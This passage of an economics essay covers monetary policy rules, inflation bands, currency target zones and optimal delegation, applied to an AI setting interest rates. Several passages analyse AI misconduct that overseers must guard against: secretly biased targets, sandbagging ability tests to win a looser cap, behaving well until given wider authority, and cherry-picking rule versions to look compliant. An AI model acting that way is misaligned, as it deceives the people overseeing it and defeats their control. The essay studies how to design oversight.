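In earlier work, the same economists had scored each era on inflation and unemployment using six loss functions, and the eras of small departures did better on all six. Their later paper, *Policy Rules and Economic Performance* (2021), divides the loss in periods of large departures by the loss in periods of small ones. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, extended the comparison to nine countries and found that more rule-like policy went with a more stable economy, mainly because inflation was steadier.

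The historical record does not by itself show that a delegator should write Taylor's formula into an AI's mandate, because rules were not randomly assigned to countries or decades. *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, a study covering 150 years of US monetary policy, explains that realised outcomes are a poor measure of a policymaker because they also depend on the economy each governor inherits and on shocks such as energy or financial crises. Volcker, for example, inherited high inflation, and his rates differed from the formula by an average of about 4.5 points, and by 8.35 points at one stage in 1982. Any comparison of outcomes will count those years against discretion, because they included both that inflation and the recession that ended it. Yet Nakamura and colleagues think he kept rates so high because the Fed had lost its credibility and needed to win it back.

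Bad times can also create departures without any change in the central bank's behaviour. Suppose a central bank always sets its rate at inflation plus 2, and the output gap is zero. At 2% inflation it sets 4%, exactly what Taylor's formula gives. At 10% inflation it sets 12%, but the formula gives 16%. A researcher would record a 4-point departure during high inflation and might blame the departure for the inflation, even if interest rates had no effect on prices. Teryoshin, who raises this problem, looked at the timing of policy changes and found signs of causation in both directions.

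Simulations avoid the problem by exposing every rule to the same kinds of shock. In *The Taylor Curves*, Nidhiri, Papell and Singh (2026) ran Taylor-type rules through a simplified version of the Fed's own model of the US economy, 5,000 times for each rule. Rules that responded more strongly to both inflation and the output gap made both steadier, but a stronger response was not always better when the score also penalised large changes in the interest rate. Inertia, which means changing the interest rate gradually, made inflation steadier and output less steady. These comparisons are cleaner than the historical ones, but they hold for the model's economy, where the researchers choose how people form expectations.

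People also disagree about which rule the Fed was supposed to have broken. Taylor had criticised it for keeping rates too low in 2003–05. Donald Kohn, a Fed official, replied that the gap was much smaller with a price index that left out food and energy, and on that index the departures in those years shrink below 2 points. Under Yellen's preferred version, with the larger weight on output, the Fed complied from 2011 to 2013 but departed from 2000 to 2004. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues found no version that would have avoided large departures over long periods. They also kept the Fed's own forecasts and output gaps out of the test, partly because a central bank has a reason to bias figures that will be used to assess it. The same precaution seems wise for an AI, which could quickly try thousands of versions and choose one that made it look compliant.

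### What the Fed could see in 1975

By today's statistics, the Fed ignored Taylor's rule in the 1970s and got a decade of high inflation. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) applied the rule to the figures officials had at the time, which made the recommended interest rate much lower. The published output gap understated output relative to the economy's potential by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and more than 10 in 1975, so the government thought the economy had far more room to grow than it did. Because the rule gives the gap a weight of one half, a 10-point error lowers the recommended rate by 5 points. Early figures also understated inflation by more than a point in the two years before it took off in 1974, which lowers the rate by at least another 1.5 points.

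With these inputs, the formula tracks the rates that the Fed actually set, so a machine applying Taylor's rule through the 1970s would have set much the same rates and quite possibly produced much the same inflation. In *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (2001), Orphanides also found that the Fed had responded strongly to its inflation forecasts both before and after Volcker took over, so a weak response to expected inflation does not explain the inflation of the 1970s either.

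This is a problem for the studies that count the later 1970s as an era of discretion. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues also used data from the time, but for the years before 1991 they estimated the output gap themselves by fitting a trend to past output, whereas Orphanides used the government's published estimates. Their estimates imply that the Fed broke the rule from 1974, while the official ones imply that it followed the rule, with disastrous results. The official figures are probably the better guide to what a rule-bound Fed would have done, since it would have needed estimates of the gap and those were the ones in common use.

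The problem also arose outside bad decades. *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides, 1997) found that in 1987–92, the years that made the rule famous, data revisions within a year typically moved the recommended rate by more than the Fed moved its actual rate from one quarter to the next.

One response is to drop the output gap. Orphanides (2026), in *Future of the Fed*, favours a formula that sets the change in the interest rate instead of its level. In a version that Nakamura and colleagues tested, the rate changes by half the difference between the forecast growth of total spending and the growth the central bank wants. If the bank wants 4% growth and forecasters expect 6%, the rate rises by one percentage point. Hetzel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, argues that the Fed in effect followed such a rule for most of the Volcker and Greenspan years. The formula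 stays close to actual policy when each quarter's calculation starts from the rate the Fed set, but it soon drifts far away when it starts from its own previous result, as it always would if an AI used it to set rates.

Rules and discretion are hard to separate in practice. Taylor once said he would like to "get rules to 80% of the decision", and Orphanides doubted that this differed much from what Taylor's opponents called discretion. Chen (2026) finds a similar mixture at the Bank of England between 1870 and 1913 in *Revisiting the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate*. The Bank had to exchange pounds for gold at a fixed price, and within that limit its directors set the interest rate without a published formula. According to one old view, they simply raised the rate when gold flowed out and lowered it when gold came back.

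Chen used 528 months of data to test which of ten indicators helped predict the next change in the rate. Gold flows did, but so did exports and industrial share prices, and their weights shifted between periods. Chen calls this "systematic discretion". The test shows only that the indicators had predictive value. Share prices may not have influenced the directors, since both may have responded to the same news. Still, the Bank seems to have been partly predictable without following a formula, which is roughly what a delegator might hope for from an AI acting within a band.

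### Target bands in New Zealand and Britain

By 1990 some governments had abandoned intermediate targets and set a band for inflation itself, starting with New Zealand. In March 1990 its finance minister and the central bank governor, Don Brash, signed an agreement to bring inflation down from about 7% to between 0% and 2%, and the law allowed the government to dismiss a governor who failed. Inflation was inside the band by the end of 1991, well ahead of the deadline, though unemployment had reached about 11%.

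The agreement made allowances for events such as tax changes and sharp movements in import prices, so the bank calculated a measure of underlying inflation that excluded them. In 1995 the published rate reached 4.6%, partly because the price index included mortgage interest, which the bank's own rate rises were pushing up. Underlying inflation was only a little above 2%. The correction was sensible, but it meant that the bank calculated the figure that could get its governor dismissed. Underlying inflation exceeded 2% again in 1996. Brash kept his post, and at the end of that year a new coalition government widened the band to 0 to 3%. In 2002 the government changed it to 1 to 3% on average over the medium term. The threat of dismissal had looked severe on paper, but in practice governments renegotiated the target, and inflation stayed low anyway.

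Britain attached a milder penalty to its band. Since 1997 the governor of the Bank of England has had to write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than a percentage point from target, explaining the miss and the remedy. No governor has lost the job over a letter. At first the Bank went almost exactly ten years without a miss. If the chance of a miss had been 32% each year, as in the earlier bell-curve example, the probability of ten such years would have been about 2%. Governor Mervyn King then wrote 14 letters between April 2007 and February 2012, and a later governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote several as inflation climbed to 11.1% in October 2022.

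Skill and an unusually calm world economy probably both contributed to the quiet decade, and we can't tell from the letters how much each mattered. Comparing countries with and without inflation targets doesn't answer the question either. As Teryoshin notes, countries usually adopted targets when inflation was volatile, and unusually volatile periods tend to be followed by calmer ones whatever the government does.

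### The inflation of 2021–23

During the pandemic, people bought more goods and fewer services, and goods became scarce. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised the price of energy and food. US inflation rose by about 8 percentage points. The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022 and eventually raised it by a little over 5 points. In early 2022 the rate was 11.25 points below what Taylor's original formula gave, the largest gap in the sixty years that Nakamura and colleagues examined. Inflation then came down without a recession.

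Critics see this as discretion at its worst. Orphanides (2026) calls it a policy error, and Hetzel argues that the Fed mistook a supply disruption for weak demand and that its stimulus caused the inflation of 2022–23. But the gap between the Fed's policy rate and the rate prescribed by a rule depends on which rule is used, as it did in 2003–05. Papell and Prodan-Boul (2025) show in *FAIT, Shortfalls, and the Federal Reserve's Strategy Review* that the gap is much smaller with inertial rules.

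The Fed may have been doing what it had promised. In 2020 it announced that it would aim for 2% inflation on average, which meant tolerating some overshoot after years of undershooting. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025), in *Did the Fed Do What It Said?*, estimate that it then responded strongly to average inflation and not to current inflation. If they are right, the episode resembles Orphanides's account of the 1970s, in which a central bank also followed a defensible rule that was badly suited to the circumstances.

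Nakamura and colleagues split a large group of countries into those that did most of their tightening before July 2022 and those that did it later. The early group, which included Brazil, Chile and Hungary, raised rates by 8.5 percentage points on average, and its inflation rose by 10.8 points. The late group, which included the United States and the euro area, raised rates by 4.2 points, and its inflation rose by 5.9. Average inflation between 1990 and 2019 accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how far countries had raised rates by July 2022. Countries with a history of high inflation had to raise rates further, and their inflation still rose more.

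Their explanation is credibility. Suppose inflation jumps by 8 points and the central bank raises its rate by 5. If people expect the 8 points to last, the real cost of borrowing has fallen by 3 points, and the extra spending pushes inflation up further. If they expect inflation to return to 2% soon, the real cost has risen by nearly 5. American forecasters' long-run expectations barely moved, so the Fed could "look through" much of the shock, meaning it did not have to respond fully to a temporary rise in prices. A central bank with a poor record has to counter both the shock and the rise in expected inflation. On this account, the Fed was using up credibility built over thirty years, and Nakamura and colleagues doubt that it could do so again while memories of the inflation were fresh. The Iran war has since caused another inflationary shock, and this time the Fed has raised rates.

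The comparison has weaknesses, and Jordi Galí pointed to several of them at the symposium. Average inflation over thirty years is a crude measure of credibility, because a country that had very high inflation in the early 1990s may have reformed long ago. In *Commentary on "Beyond the Taylor Rule"* (Galí, 2025) he also compares ten-year real interest rates, which affect investment in houses and factories more than overnight rates do. These rose by similar amounts in Brazil and the United States, even though Brazil raised its policy rate by about twice as much. The early group may also have raised rates more because it faced larger shocks, and we can't observe what a central bank with the Fed's reputation would have done if it had faced Brazil's shocks. The results fit the idea that a good record gives a central bank more flexibility, but they don't show how much, or that the Fed used it well.

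### Starting without a record

An AI policymaker would have no record on inflation for the public to judge. Nakamura and colleagues think simple rules may be close to the best available policy for central banks with modest credibility, so a new AI should probably start close to a published formula and earn the right to depart from it. But the formula should not be strictly binding. If a law had kept the Fed within 2 points of Taylor's original rule in early 2022, the Fed would have had to set its rate above 9%, whereas a peak of about 5.5% proved to be enough.

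*A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces* (Kedia, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers a better model, though it was written for the human Fed. The Fed would choose its own rule and revise it only at scheduled reviews. If it departed from the rule, it would have to give a written reason and a plan to return, and testify to Congress. For an AI, the delegator should also name the price index, given the awkwardness of New Zealand's central bank using its own inflation measure, and have someone else estimate the output gap, given the problems with those estimates in the 1970s. Galí suggests measures of credibility that would work for a new policymaker, such as how much long-run inflation expectations move when actual inflation does. If expectations hardly move for several years, including at least one bad year, the delegator has a reason to allow larger departures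 from the rule.

It would take a long time to tell from inflation outcomes alone whether the AI is pursuing its assigned target. Suppose chance gives yearly inflation a standard deviation of one point and the AI secretly aims half a point too high. It takes about 16 years of data before that bias is twice as large as the statistical error in the average, and by then the delegator will have replaced the model many times. The public can judge much sooner whether the AI sets the rates its published formula implies and explains the exceptions, because it can check eight times a year.

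## How wide should the permitted range be?

If a new AI policymaker should start close to a published formula and earn the right to depart from it, the delegator has to decide how much room to allow. Economists call this the delegation problem. The delegator controls a decision but lacks the information to make it well. The policymaker has that information, but its goals differ slightly from the delegator's. A wider range lets the policymaker use more of what it knows, but also gives it more room to pursue its own goals.

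Bengt Holmström set out the problem in 1977. In his version, the delegator cannot pay or fine the policymaker, which rules out Walsh's contract. It can only choose which decisions to allow, and the policymaker then picks its favourite among them. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set of permitted decisions for a wide class of cases and found that an unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. The theory suits an AI because a fine works only if training has made the AI prefer to avoid fines, whereas removing an option works whatever the AI's preferences are.

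### The best cap for a known bias

Suppose the right interest rate could be anything from 1% to 6%, with every value equally likely, and the AI can see the right rate but the legislature can't. Let θ be the right rate on a scale where 0 stands for 1% and 1 stands for 6%. The loss is the squared distance between θ and the rate the AI sets. The AI wants θ + b, where b is its bias. If b is 0.1, the AI always wants a rate half a percentage point too high.

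With no limit, the AI sets θ + b and the loss is always b². If the legislature fixes the rate in advance, its best choice is 3.5%, the middle of the scale. The expected loss is then 1/12, or 0.0833, which corresponds to a typical miss of 1.4 percentage points.

A cap can do better than either. Moving the cap slightly matters only when the AI would like to exceed it, so the cap should equal the average right rate in those cases. The AI would like to exceed a cap of c whenever the right rate, θ, is above c − b. The average of θ between c − b and 1 is (c − b + 1)/2, which equals c when c = 1 − b.

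When θ is below 1 − 2b, the AI gets the rate it prefers and the loss is b². When θ is higher, the rate stays at 1 − b, which is anywhere from b too high to b too low, and these cases add 2b³/3 to the expected loss. The total expected loss is (1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no limit | Loss with a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (half a point) | 0.9 (5.5%) | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
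| 0.4 (two points) | 0.6 (4%) | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |

With the small bias, nearly all the benefit comes from letting the AI choose the rate, and the cap reduces the loss by only 13%. With the large bias, an uncapped AI causes almost twice the loss of a fixed rate, and even the best cap reduces the loss by only 10% compared with the fixed rate. The cap helps most in between. At a bias of about 1.4 points, an uncapped AI and a fixed rate both produce a loss of 0.0833, and the cap lowers it to 0.0513. Once the bias reaches 2.5 points, the best cap is the middle of the scale, which leaves the AI no useful freedom.

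A biased AI can still be better than an unbiased human who knows less. With a bias of one point and the best cap, the AI's expected loss is 0.029, compared with 0.04 for an unbiased committee whose typical miss is one point. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more generally. Handing an AI every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, but a misaligned AI that can do more may still be the better choice for a particular set of problems.

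The solution has no floor because this AI never wants a rate that is too low. An AI with the temptation in Barro and Gordon's model would need a floor at b and no cap. Having both makes sense when the delegator doesn't know which way the AI is biased. Laussel and Long studied a voter who writes a constitution for a politician with unknown views, and found that the voter should impose both a floor and a cap. The range between them should widen as the state of the world becomes more uncertain. Likewise, if the right interest rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, an AI with a half-point bias should have a cap of 9.5% instead of 5.5%.

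### When a simple range is not the best set

The example assumes that every value of θ is equally likely, losses are squared errors, and the bias is constant. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) reviews how later work relaxed these assumptions. If the bias grows or shrinks sharply with circumstances, the best permitted set may be just two values. With a constant bias, a single range remains best as long as high values of θ don't become rare too quickly. Roughly, raising θ by the size of the bias should not make it more than about 63% less likely, which is easy to satisfy when the bias is small.

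Ball and Gao's model adds the assumption that the policymaker must make an effort to find out which decision is right. The best set of permitted decisions may then have a gap in the middle, around the choice the policymaker would make if it knew nothing. Banning that safe choice gives the policymaker a reason to investigate. A legislature probably doesn't need this ban for an AI, because it can pay for more computing time and order the AI to do more analysis.

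### An AI whose aims are unknown

A legislature is unlikely to know its AI's bias to the nearest half point. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work through the same example with an unknown bias that is never negative. The best cap is then

1 − √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance describe the legislature's beliefs about the bias. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, so the best cap is 0.72, or about 4.6%. If the legislature knew that the bias was exactly 0.2, the cap would be 5%. Uncertainty with the same average bias tightens the cap because the loss grows with the square of the error.

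Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the legislature cannot improve on a single cap by asking the AI about its aims or letting it choose among several caps, provided that the single cap is at least as high as every possible bias. The legislature would like to give a more biased AI a tighter cap, but a more biased AI prefers a looser one. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* also finds that a single cap is best when large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones.

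Tests of ability can help the delegator set caps, but only if abler systems are less biased. An AI can deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot score above it. The delegator can therefore safely give higher scorers a higher cap when abler systems are less biased. If abler systems are more biased, the delegator would want to give them a lower cap, but they would then underperform to get the higher one, so the test would be no better than giving every system the same cap.

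Bergemann and colleagues also show that a cap changes which AI the delegator should want. In their illustration, developers can lower the AI's average bias only by making it less predictable. With no limits, the best compromise has an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. With the best cap, the delegator prefers an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.20, because the cap limits the damage from the worst cases.

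### Allowing for a hostile AI

So far the AI has wanted roughly what the legislature wants, plus a bias. Suppose instead that it sees the right rate and always picks the permitted rate farthest from it. Give it a band of width w centred on ½. Its choice then misses θ by the distance from θ to the centre plus half the width of the band, and the expected loss is

1/12 + w/4 + w²/4

At w = 0.8, which means a band from 1.5% to 5.5%, this loss is 0.443, more than five times the loss from a fixed rate. The typical miss is 3.3 percentage points. With a perfectly aligned AI in the same band, the loss would be only (1 − w)³/12, or 0.0007.

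These two formulas show how much the right width depends on the delegator's trust. Suppose the AI is hostile with probability p and perfectly aligned otherwise. The expected loss is then smallest when (1 − p)(1 − w)² = p(1 + 2w).

| Chance that the AI is hostile | Best width | Permitted interest rates | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 | 1.4% to 5.6% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 2.2% to 4.8% | 0.036 |
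| 30% | 0.22 | 3.0% to 4.0% | 0.073 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 3.5% only | 0.083 |

The imaginary mandate's band of 2% to 5% has a width of 0.6, which is best if the legislature thinks there is about a 7% chance that the AI is hostile. Few people could justify choosing 7% over 2% or 15%, so the table is more useful for checking whether a proposed band is consistent with its supporters' stated beliefs than for choosing one. For example, a legislator who thinks there is a one in three chance that the AI is working against the country should not vote for a three-point band.

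An AI that always chooses the worst option is an extreme case, and its overseers would probably notice and remove it before long, which is a reason for somewhat wider bands. But squared errors may understate the harm from a very wrong rate during a banking panic, which is a reason for narrower ones. Setting the width still requires an estimate of how likely the AI is to have bad aims.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an AI that may be either helpful or hostile to its user. They limit what the AI is told instead of what it may do. The AI advises on which patients need a treatment, and the user decides which patient characteristics to show it. Suppose the user knows that 25% of patients need treatment and shows the AI only a characteristic that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause the wrong treatment of at most 1% of patients. Letting the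 AI influence the treatment of more patients increases both the good it can do if helpful and the harm it can do if hostile.

In their model, when the share needing treatment is clearly low or clearly high, the two outcomes trade off at a constant rate, so a user who simply weighs them against each other will trust the AI fully or not at all. The interest-rate example instead favours intermediate widths, because each increase in width helps an aligned AI less than the last and adds more to the harm a hostile one can do.

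### Caps on inflation

The monetary version of the problem is more complicated because the public reacts to the limits. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) use a model like Barro and Gordon's in which the central bank has private information about the economy. The bank shares society's goals, so its bias comes entirely from time inconsistency. They find that the best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation, below which the bank may do as it likes.

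In their main example, society's welfare is

−½[(U + x − π)² + (π − s)²]

Here π is inflation, x is the inflation the public expects, and s is a number only the central bank can see, which raises or lowers the least harmful inflation rate. U is the natural rate of unemployment, and it also measures the temptation to create surprise inflation. A bank that could commit would choose π = s/2, but a bank with full discretion ends up choosing π = U + s/2, so its inflation is always U too high.

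Suppose s is equally likely to take any value from −2 to 2, so that the ideal inflation rate varies from one point below normal to one point above. If U is 0.5, the best cap is 0.63 points above normal. The cap binds about 37% of the time and reduces average inflation from 0.5 to 0.23 points above normal. If U is 1, the best cap is 0.38 points above normal and binds 62% of the time. Once U reaches 2, the bank should have no discretion. As with the earlier 0.4% cap, part of the effect comes from lower expected inflation.

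Athey and colleagues need two conditions to show that a fixed cap is best. The first is that a higher value of s always makes extra inflation more attractive. The second, called the monotone hazard condition, restricts how the likelihood of different values of s can vary. Uniform distributions and bell curves both meet it. Without it, the best cap may depend on what the bank has reported in the past. When both conditions hold, there's no need to punish a bank for having hit its cap last year. The model also assumes that each year's s is independent of the last, which is not how recessions or oil shocks usually behave.

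Two features of the model matter for an AI. First, the bank chooses inflation exactly, so the cap on inflation acts as a limit on its policy instrument. In practice, the cap would have to become a floor on the interest rate. Second, discretion has value only because the bank has information that the law can't refer to. If an AI's data and program were public, the law could in principle specify its response to every situation. The case for giving such an AI discretion would then rest on people's inability to work out or check those responses in advance.

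Ippei Fujiwara and colleagues reached a different answer using a richer model, in which current inflation depends on expected future inflation, as in the two-year oil shock. They found that the central bank should have both an upper and a lower limit on inflation, and that the limits should depend on what happened before. A legislature could therefore enforce an earlier promise by temporarily lowering the upper limit after an oil shock. But it would have to rewrite the limits often, which would give it more opportunities to interfere.

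*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) reached a closely related result for personal savings. People know that they will be tempted to spend too much, but they also want to be able to spend more if a real need arises. The best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and under further conditions that minimum is the only restriction needed. The delegator in this model is the same person at an earlier date. A legislature that wants to protect an AI from the legislature's own future demands is in a similar position.

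*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two of the results. It shows that the best plan can include "money-burning", where a person must accept a pure loss to choose a particular option. The equivalent in a mandate would be an escape clause with a penalty. For example, the AI could set a rate below the floor in an emergency, but only by giving up some of its freedom for the following year. The penalty would deter an AI only if it valued that freedom.

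### Simple terms when the options are unknown

All these calculations assume that the delegator knows what the policymaker can do. Gabriel Carroll dropped that assumption in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). In his model, an employer knows some of a worker's options, suspects there are others, and judges each contract by the profit it guarantees whatever the unknown options turn out to be. The best contract by that measure pays the worker a fixed share of output.

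Suppose the employer knows of one method, which produces 100 and costs the worker 16 in effort. With a 40% share, the worker nets 40 − 16 = 24 from this method and will switch only to one that nets at least as much. Any such method must produce at least 60 on average, because 40% of anything less is below 24. The employer keeps the other 60% of output, so is sure of at least 36 on average. Suppose instead that the employer pays a bonus of 40 for any output of 50 or more. The worker might know an effortless method that produces 50 slightly more than 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. On average, this method pays the worker slightly over 24 and leaves the employer with about 6.

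A reward for keeping inflation inside a target band resembles the bonus, because it treats every outcome inside the band as equally good and so leaves room for unexpected ways of just qualifying. Carroll's argument supports a penalty that grows steadily with the damage. The argument doesn't directly justify a lever band, which involves no reward, and it depends on the worker wanting the money. Bergemann and colleagues place their work partly in this tradition, since they too allow for an AI whose abilities the delegator doesn't know. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, also favours strict, blunt rules, because of how AI traders would read a central bank.

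### Changing the limits as evidence comes in

A delegator could also adjust the AI's authority as it learns how well the AI performs. Two papers from 2026 simulate this.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study a project that passes back and forth between a human and an AI. The AI is cheaper, but its mistakes cluster, with each one making others more likely for a while. There is some evidence for this clustering in records of AI coding sessions and other multi-step tasks, where predictive models that used past errors predicted later ones better than models that didn't. The researchers then trained a program to decide how carefully the human should check the work and when to hand over control, and tested it in an artificial environment.

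The score combines the quality of the project with its costs and risks. When the AI started in charge, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. A benchmark with full information scored −93.3, so the program achieved about 93% of the possible improvement. When the human started in charge, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over. With the same start, a version without a memory of when errors had occurred scored −97.2, worse than leaving the human in charge.

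The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in charge, the human was in charge 46% of the time in the main case, 0.9% when errors clustered half as strongly, and 74% when they clustered one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below its normal level to 25% above it reduced the human's share of the time from 76% to 14%. A delegator would need good estimates of both the clustering and the fixed cost to use this method.

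Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees every error promptly and that checking prevents later ones. The first assumption can nearly hold for a coding project, but not for a central bank, because the effects of a bad rate decision may take more than a year to appear.

In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) describes an organisation that takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an established method, and changes the AI's weight as evidence about its reliability accumulates. If a formula gives an interest rate of 4%, the AI recommends 5% and its weight is 0.3, the rate is 4.3%. Unlike a band, this weighting reduces small departures from the formula as well as large ones. The AI's stated confidence doesn't by itself affect the weight.

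Dixon tested the method on simulated investment portfolios, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. When the AI was excellent, the mixed portfolio earned 6.1% a year, compared with 4.7% for the established method alone and 8.9% for following the AI completely. The mixed portfolio captured about a third of the available gain. When the AI started well and then failed, following it completely lost 2.5% a year, and the portfolio fell as much as 34.8% from its peak. The mixed portfolio earned 5.6% a year and fell at most 12.5%, about the same fall as with the established method alone. When the AI was bad throughout, the mixed portfolio earned 1.3% a year, compared with 2.0% for ignoring the AI.

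Dixon also compared the method with five simpler rules and found that it scored best for three of the four kinds of AI. For a persistently poor AI, a rule that moved quickly back towards the established method did slightly better. But Dixon's method was designed to maximise the kind of objective that the score measured. On risk-adjusted investment returns, Dixon's method only tied for first with a rule of trusting the AI whenever it reported high confidence.

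In both simulations the AI makes mistakes but doesn't try to influence how much authority it gets. A hostile AI could behave well until the delegator widened its band. If the band widened from 0.2 to 0.8 in the interest-rate example, the expected loss from such an AI would rise from 0.14 to 0.44. A delegator that widens the band after several good years should therefore ask whether a hostile AI would have behaved any differently.

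## What happens when markets test an announced band?

Once a delegator publishes a band, traders can try to profit from it, and how much they can make depends on what the band limits. A lever band limits the policymaker's own decisions. Some central banks have gone further and promised to keep a market price, such as an exchange rate or the yield on a government bond, inside a range. To keep that promise, the central bank has to buy or sell at the edge of the range for as long as anyone wants to trade. If the edge is set at the wrong price, traders profit at the central bank's expense.

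A target band for inflation doesn't have this problem, because no central bank offers to trade inflation at 3%.

### A believed band and a doubted one

Krugman (1991), in *Target Zones and Exchange Rate Dynamics*, showed that a band can steady an exchange rate even while the central bank does nothing. The idea fits in one line:

s = x + 4 × (expected yearly change in s)

Here s is the exchange rate, as a percentage above or below the middle of the band, and a higher s means a weaker currency. The fundamentals, x, are everything else that moves the exchange rate, such as the money supply, in the same units. If traders expect the currency to weaken, they sell it now, so it weakens immediately. The 4 comes from a numerical example in *Trigger Strategies and Price Dynamics in Equity and Foreign Exchange Markets* (Krugman, 1987). In that example, the band extends 10% either side of the middle,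 and the fundamentals wander at random with a standard deviation of 20% a year.

Without a band, traders have no reason to expect a move in either direction, so s equals x. The exchange rate then has an even chance of leaving the 10% range within about ten weeks.

Now suppose everyone believes the central bank will defend the band. Near the top, the rate has more room to fall than to rise, so traders expect it to fall, and that expectation holds it down today. When the fundamentals have drifted by 32%, traders expect the rate to fall by about 5.5% a year, which keeps it at roughly 32 − 4 × 5.5 = 10%. The central bank has an even chance of not having to act for more than two years. Krugman calls this period the "target zone honeymoon".

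The rate reaches the edge of the band sooner when traders doubt that the central bank will defend it. If they see only a 50% chance of a defence, the rate reaches the edge when the fundamentals have drifted by just 16%, and there is an even chance of this happening within six months. If the central bank then defends the band, traders believe in it fully and the rate jumps back to about 6.6%. If it doesn't, the rate jumps to 16%. A small piece of news can therefore cause a large move when the rate is at the edge of a doubted band.

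Actual exchange rates have not fitted the model well. The model implies that rates should spend much of their time near the edges of the band, but European rates tended to cluster in the middle, partly because central banks intervened early and traders doubted the bands. The simple model also leaves out the possibility that the central bank will run out of foreign currency. According to Krugman and Rotemberg's *Target Zones with Limited Reserves*, the smooth behaviour the model predicts near the edge occurs only when reserves are large enough, and a central bank with smaller reserves can face a sudden attack on its currency.

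### Sterling in 1992

Britain joined the European exchange-rate mechanism (ERM) in October 1990 and promised to keep the pound within 6% of 2.95 German marks, which put the floor at about 2.78. By September 1992 the country was in recession, and many homeowners had mortgage payments that rose with the central bank's interest rate.

Suppose a trader borrows pounds for a week at 15% a year and holds marks that earn 9%. The interest difference costs about 0.1%. If the floor holds, the pound might recover by 1%, so the trader loses about 1.1%. If the floor breaks, the pound might fall by 10%. The bet is worth making if the chance of a break is above about 10%. To deter a trader who puts that chance at one half, the interest cost for the week would have to be roughly 5%, or about 250% a year. Sweden's central bank raised its overnight rate to 500% that September, which let it put off floating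 its currency for two months.

Selling also raises the interest rate needed to defend the floor. A government that would accept rates of 12% but not 15% can hold its floor against a few sellers but not against many. A trader who expects others to sell therefore has a reason to join them, and together they can break a floor that would otherwise have survived.

*Britain's Last Currency Crisis* (Naef, 2022) reconstructs the attack from the Bank of England's archives. Naef's daily index of pressure, which combines exchange rates, interest rates and intervention, showed nothing alarming for the pound until the last few days. On the evening of September 15, news agencies reported that the president of the Bundesbank, Helmut Schlesinger, had said further pressure on currencies could not be ruled out. By morning the pound had fallen below its floor. The British government hesitated, announcing a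 rise in interest rates from 10% to 12% at 11:00 instead of the usual 9:45. At 2:15 it announced a further rise to 15%. The pound stayed at its floor, and Britain left the ERM that evening.

The Bank of England spent $22 billion in a few hours, at a time when traders worldwide exchanged $880 billion of currency a day. It received pounds in return, so it did not lose all of that money. The British Treasury's best estimate of the cost was £3.3 billion, according to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*.

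France spent even more, $35 billion between September 17 and 25, and stayed in the ERM. Within 23 trading days it had bought it all back at a small profit. Naef attributes the difference to France's stronger commitment to the European project and greater support from Germany. Luck probably helped too, since French voters narrowly approved the treaty on monetary union on September 20. Traders attacked the franc again the next summer, and in August 1993 European governments widened most of the bands from 2.25% either side to 15%. The pressure then eased, since traders had much less to aim at with the edges so far away.

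### The Swiss franc, 2011–15

A central bank needs foreign currency to hold its own currency up, but it can hold it down with money it creates itself. Martin (2016), in *Comments on "Reverse Speculative Attacks"*, describes the conventional view that holding a currency down is therefore no problem.

Switzerland tested that view from September 6, 2011, when the Swiss National Bank promised to buy unlimited euros to stop the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. For a while the floor seemed to produce the honeymoon effect that Krugman described. Bernholz (2015), who had been among the first to propose the floor, writes that the announcement stopped people from betting against the bank, so the bank only occasionally had to intervene strongly.

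By 2014 the Swiss National Bank had bought nearly $500 billion worth of euros, according to the Minneapolis Fed. It abandoned its floor on the euro's value in francs on January 15, 2015, days after policymakers had called it necessary (Treasury & Risk, 2015). The franc rose by as much as 29% against the euro that day. The bank lost 23 billion francs over the year, 20 billion of it on foreign currency, according to Swissinfo's *SNB reports CHF23 billion loss* (2016).

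The bank could still create francs, but it feared what would happen if it kept doing so. In *Reverse Speculative Attacks*, Amador, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) model a central bank that wants to keep its currency down but worries about future losses on the foreign money it buys. Such a bank can build up huge reserves and then let its currency rise. If the franc eventually rises by 15% against the euro, every additional 100 billion francs' worth of euros the bank buys adds about 13 billion francs to its loss.

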